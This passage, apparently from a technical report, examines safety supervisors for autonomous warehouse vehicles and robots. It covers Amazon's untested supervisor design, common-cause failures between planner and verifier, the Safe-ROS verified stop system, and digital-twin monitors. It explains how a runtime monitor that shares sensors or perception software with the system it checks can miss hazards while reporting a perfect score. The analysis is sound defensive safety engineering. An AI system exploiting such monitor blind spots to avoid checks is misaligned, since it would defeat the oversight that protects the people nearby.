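Amazon has published a design and a test plan, but no results. In March 2026, Negri described the analysis, architecture and simulation as ongoing, and the 30-day pilot with 10 vehicles and the six-month trial with 120 had no dates. No results from either appear to have been published by early December 2026. The presentation concludes that the architecture satisfies all eight safety requirements, but so far this means only that each requirement has a part of the architecture assigned to it.

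Some of the targets need more work. Negri treats a delay of 150 milliseconds as an unsafe control action but also allows a stop command to take that long. The requirements for a fast stop and for detecting at least 98% of hazards depend on the existing vehicle rather than the supervisor, yet in Negri's own scenarios that vehicle takes 180 milliseconds and its accuracy falls to 91.7%. The 98% target is also modest, because the software could miss 1,000 hazards in the planned 50,000 test scenarios and still pass.

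Another requirement is to investigate when a safety indicator worsens by more than 5%. If accuracy fell steadily in the scenario with the new lamps, it would take about ten weeks to trigger an investigation.

The pilots can reveal design mistakes and needless stops, but they are too short to show that serious accidents are rare. If 120 vehicles ran day and night for six months, they would log about 525,000 hours. If there were no accidents, engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 175,000 hours. For comparison, the ISO standard requires person detection to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

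### When planner and verifier make the same mistake

In a common-cause failure, one fault causes errors in both the planner and the verifier. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. For example, if solids clog a pipe tap that two pressure sensors share, the solids are the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* quotes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, which defines a common-cause failure as the simultaneous failure of separate channels that leads the whole system to fail.

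The probability that both planner and verifier miss a person is

P(both miss) = P(planner misses) × P(verifier misses, given that the planner has missed)

Suppose the planner and the verifier each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the verifier also misses one in 1,000 of the people the planner misses, so both miss one person in a million. If they use the same camera and the same detection software, the verifier misses everyone the planner misses, so both miss one person in 1,000, the same as the planner alone.

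Most designs are somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance of a miss for each, and *β* the share of misses that come from a shared cause. The chance that both miss is then about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Chance that both miss a person |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A shared cause behind only 5% of misses makes a double miss about 50 times as likely. That cause then accounts for 98% of double misses, so reducing the other errors does little to prevent them.

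To find coupling factors, Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same hardware, software, installers, maintenance procedures or location. Two identical laser scanners side by side near the floor share most of these, and both miss a glass door. The failures don't have to begin at the same time. Dust can blind one scanner on Monday and the other on Thursday, and if nobody has cleaned the first by then, the vehicle has no working scanner.

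Negri's supervisor may have this problem, because the diagram shows no sensors of its own. One of its tasks is to calculate in real time what share of hazards the vehicle detects, which requires knowing about the hazards the vehicle missed. If the monitor uses the same perception software as the vehicle, a missed person is left out of both the detected hazards and the total, so the score stays perfect. The predictor's virtual floor would also omit that person. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when a learned model judges a robot's plans, its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system it judges.

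Functions that run independent software can still fail together if they share sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves a safety guarantee for a design in which the trusted layer uses some results from learned components. It treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, although both use the same sensors. The proof also assumes that the trusted layer never makes an error within its verified domain. Mud on a shared lens could mislead both functions at once, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

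### A proved safety program on a shared computer

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a safety system for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Its one rule is that the robot must stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A short program reads the laser data and requests the stop. A second program sits between the navigation software and the wheels and replaces every speed command with zero while the request is active.

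They checked both programs formally. For the first, a model checker confirmed that

G(too_close → F stopped)

where G means "always" and F means "at some point". Whenever the program's internal record contains "too close", it later contains "stopped". For the second, an automatic prover showed that a stop request always produces a zero command and that other commands pass unchanged.

The robot then toured three inspection points in a simulator and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped every time. In the simulator, the safety system intervened so often that they had to adjust the planner to keep the robot farther from obstacles.

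The proofs leave out perception errors, message delays and faults in the motors. "At some point" also sets no deadline, so a robot that stops ten seconds later satisfies the formula. With the example vehicle's brakes and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, 5 centimetres is enough to stop only from speeds below about 0.22 m/s.

Benjumea and colleagues intended the safety system to be fully separate from the navigation software, but in this prototype the two share the robot, the laser data and the computer. They differ in programming language and design, which protects against a bug in one of them but not against a dirty laser. Both also depend on the same small program that converts the laser's three-dimensional points into a flat scan. If this converter crashed, the safety program would receive no readings below 5 centimetres, so it wouldn't request a stop unless some other part of the software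 detected that the readings had stopped. The researchers want to use separate computers and additional sensors in a final version.

### Separate sensors, physics monitors and digital twins

The most direct remedy is to give the verifier its own sensors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends monitoring a robot through channels separate from its main software, for example with extra sensors that cross-check its perception. Today's safety scanner already does this for a planner that relies on cameras. A second sensor adds more protection if it works on a different principle from the first, because fewer conditions blind both.

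The second sensor also has to cover the same area as the first. Negri requires the vehicle to keep detecting people in at least 99% of scenarios in which one sensor fails. But if the laser scanner fails, the remaining camera only faces forwards and can't detect someone beside or behind the vehicle. The vehicle would have to stop, or at least avoid turning and reversing. The 99% target is higher than the 98% required when both sensors work, so the two targets probably refer to different sets of tests.

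Extra sensors cause more needless stops. If the vehicle stops whenever either of two sensors reports a person, and each gives one false alarm an hour, it stops needlessly about twice an hour instead of once.

A physics monitor compares measurements that should agree. In the example with the moved pallets, the map puts the rack 1.00 metre away, but a direct laser measurement gives 0.80. The mismatch alone doesn't show which figure is wrong, but the verifier can use the shorter one so that the vehicle brakes in time. When no second measurement is available, the verifier can follow Or's proposal and widen its margins as its information gets older or less certain. This works for delays that the system can measure, but not for a person the sensors never detected, because there is no estimate to add a margin to.

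A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that receives data from the machine as it runs. In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024), Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues connected a small two-wheeled robot to a twin on a remote computer and designed three monitors. One compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, another compares the speed of the wheels with the robot's actual speed, and the third checks for faulty laser readings.

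The experiment tested only the speed monitor, which raised the commanded speed when the robot fell behind. On a yoga mat with objects underneath, the robot got stuck on the bumps without the monitor but got over them with it. The monitor also reduced the mean squared difference between commanded and actual speed by 41%. This result concerns performance rather than safety, and a forklift whose wheels slip on oil would usually need to slow down rather than speed up.

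The twin received all its data from the robot's own sensors. At first, the position estimate relied partly on the wheels, so when they spun without moving the robot, the twin's data showed movement. The researchers switched to a method that uses only the laser. The speed check no longer depends on the wheels, but the check now fails if the laser does.

The monitor for faulty laser readings could even hide an obstacle. It treats a reading as an error if it differs sharply from the readings on both sides. The robot's laser takes one reading per degree, so at 2.5 metres the readings are about 4 centimetres apart. A ladder's leg may appear in only one reading, which the monitor would then treat as an error.

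*Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately, because a shared fault can disable several at once. Negri's plan already includes deliberate faults and simulated sensor failures. For a vehicle with a separate verifier, testers could cover one scanner, move a mapped pallet stack or delay the data by 180 milliseconds, and record whether the verifier still rejects unsafe plans that the planner marks as safe.
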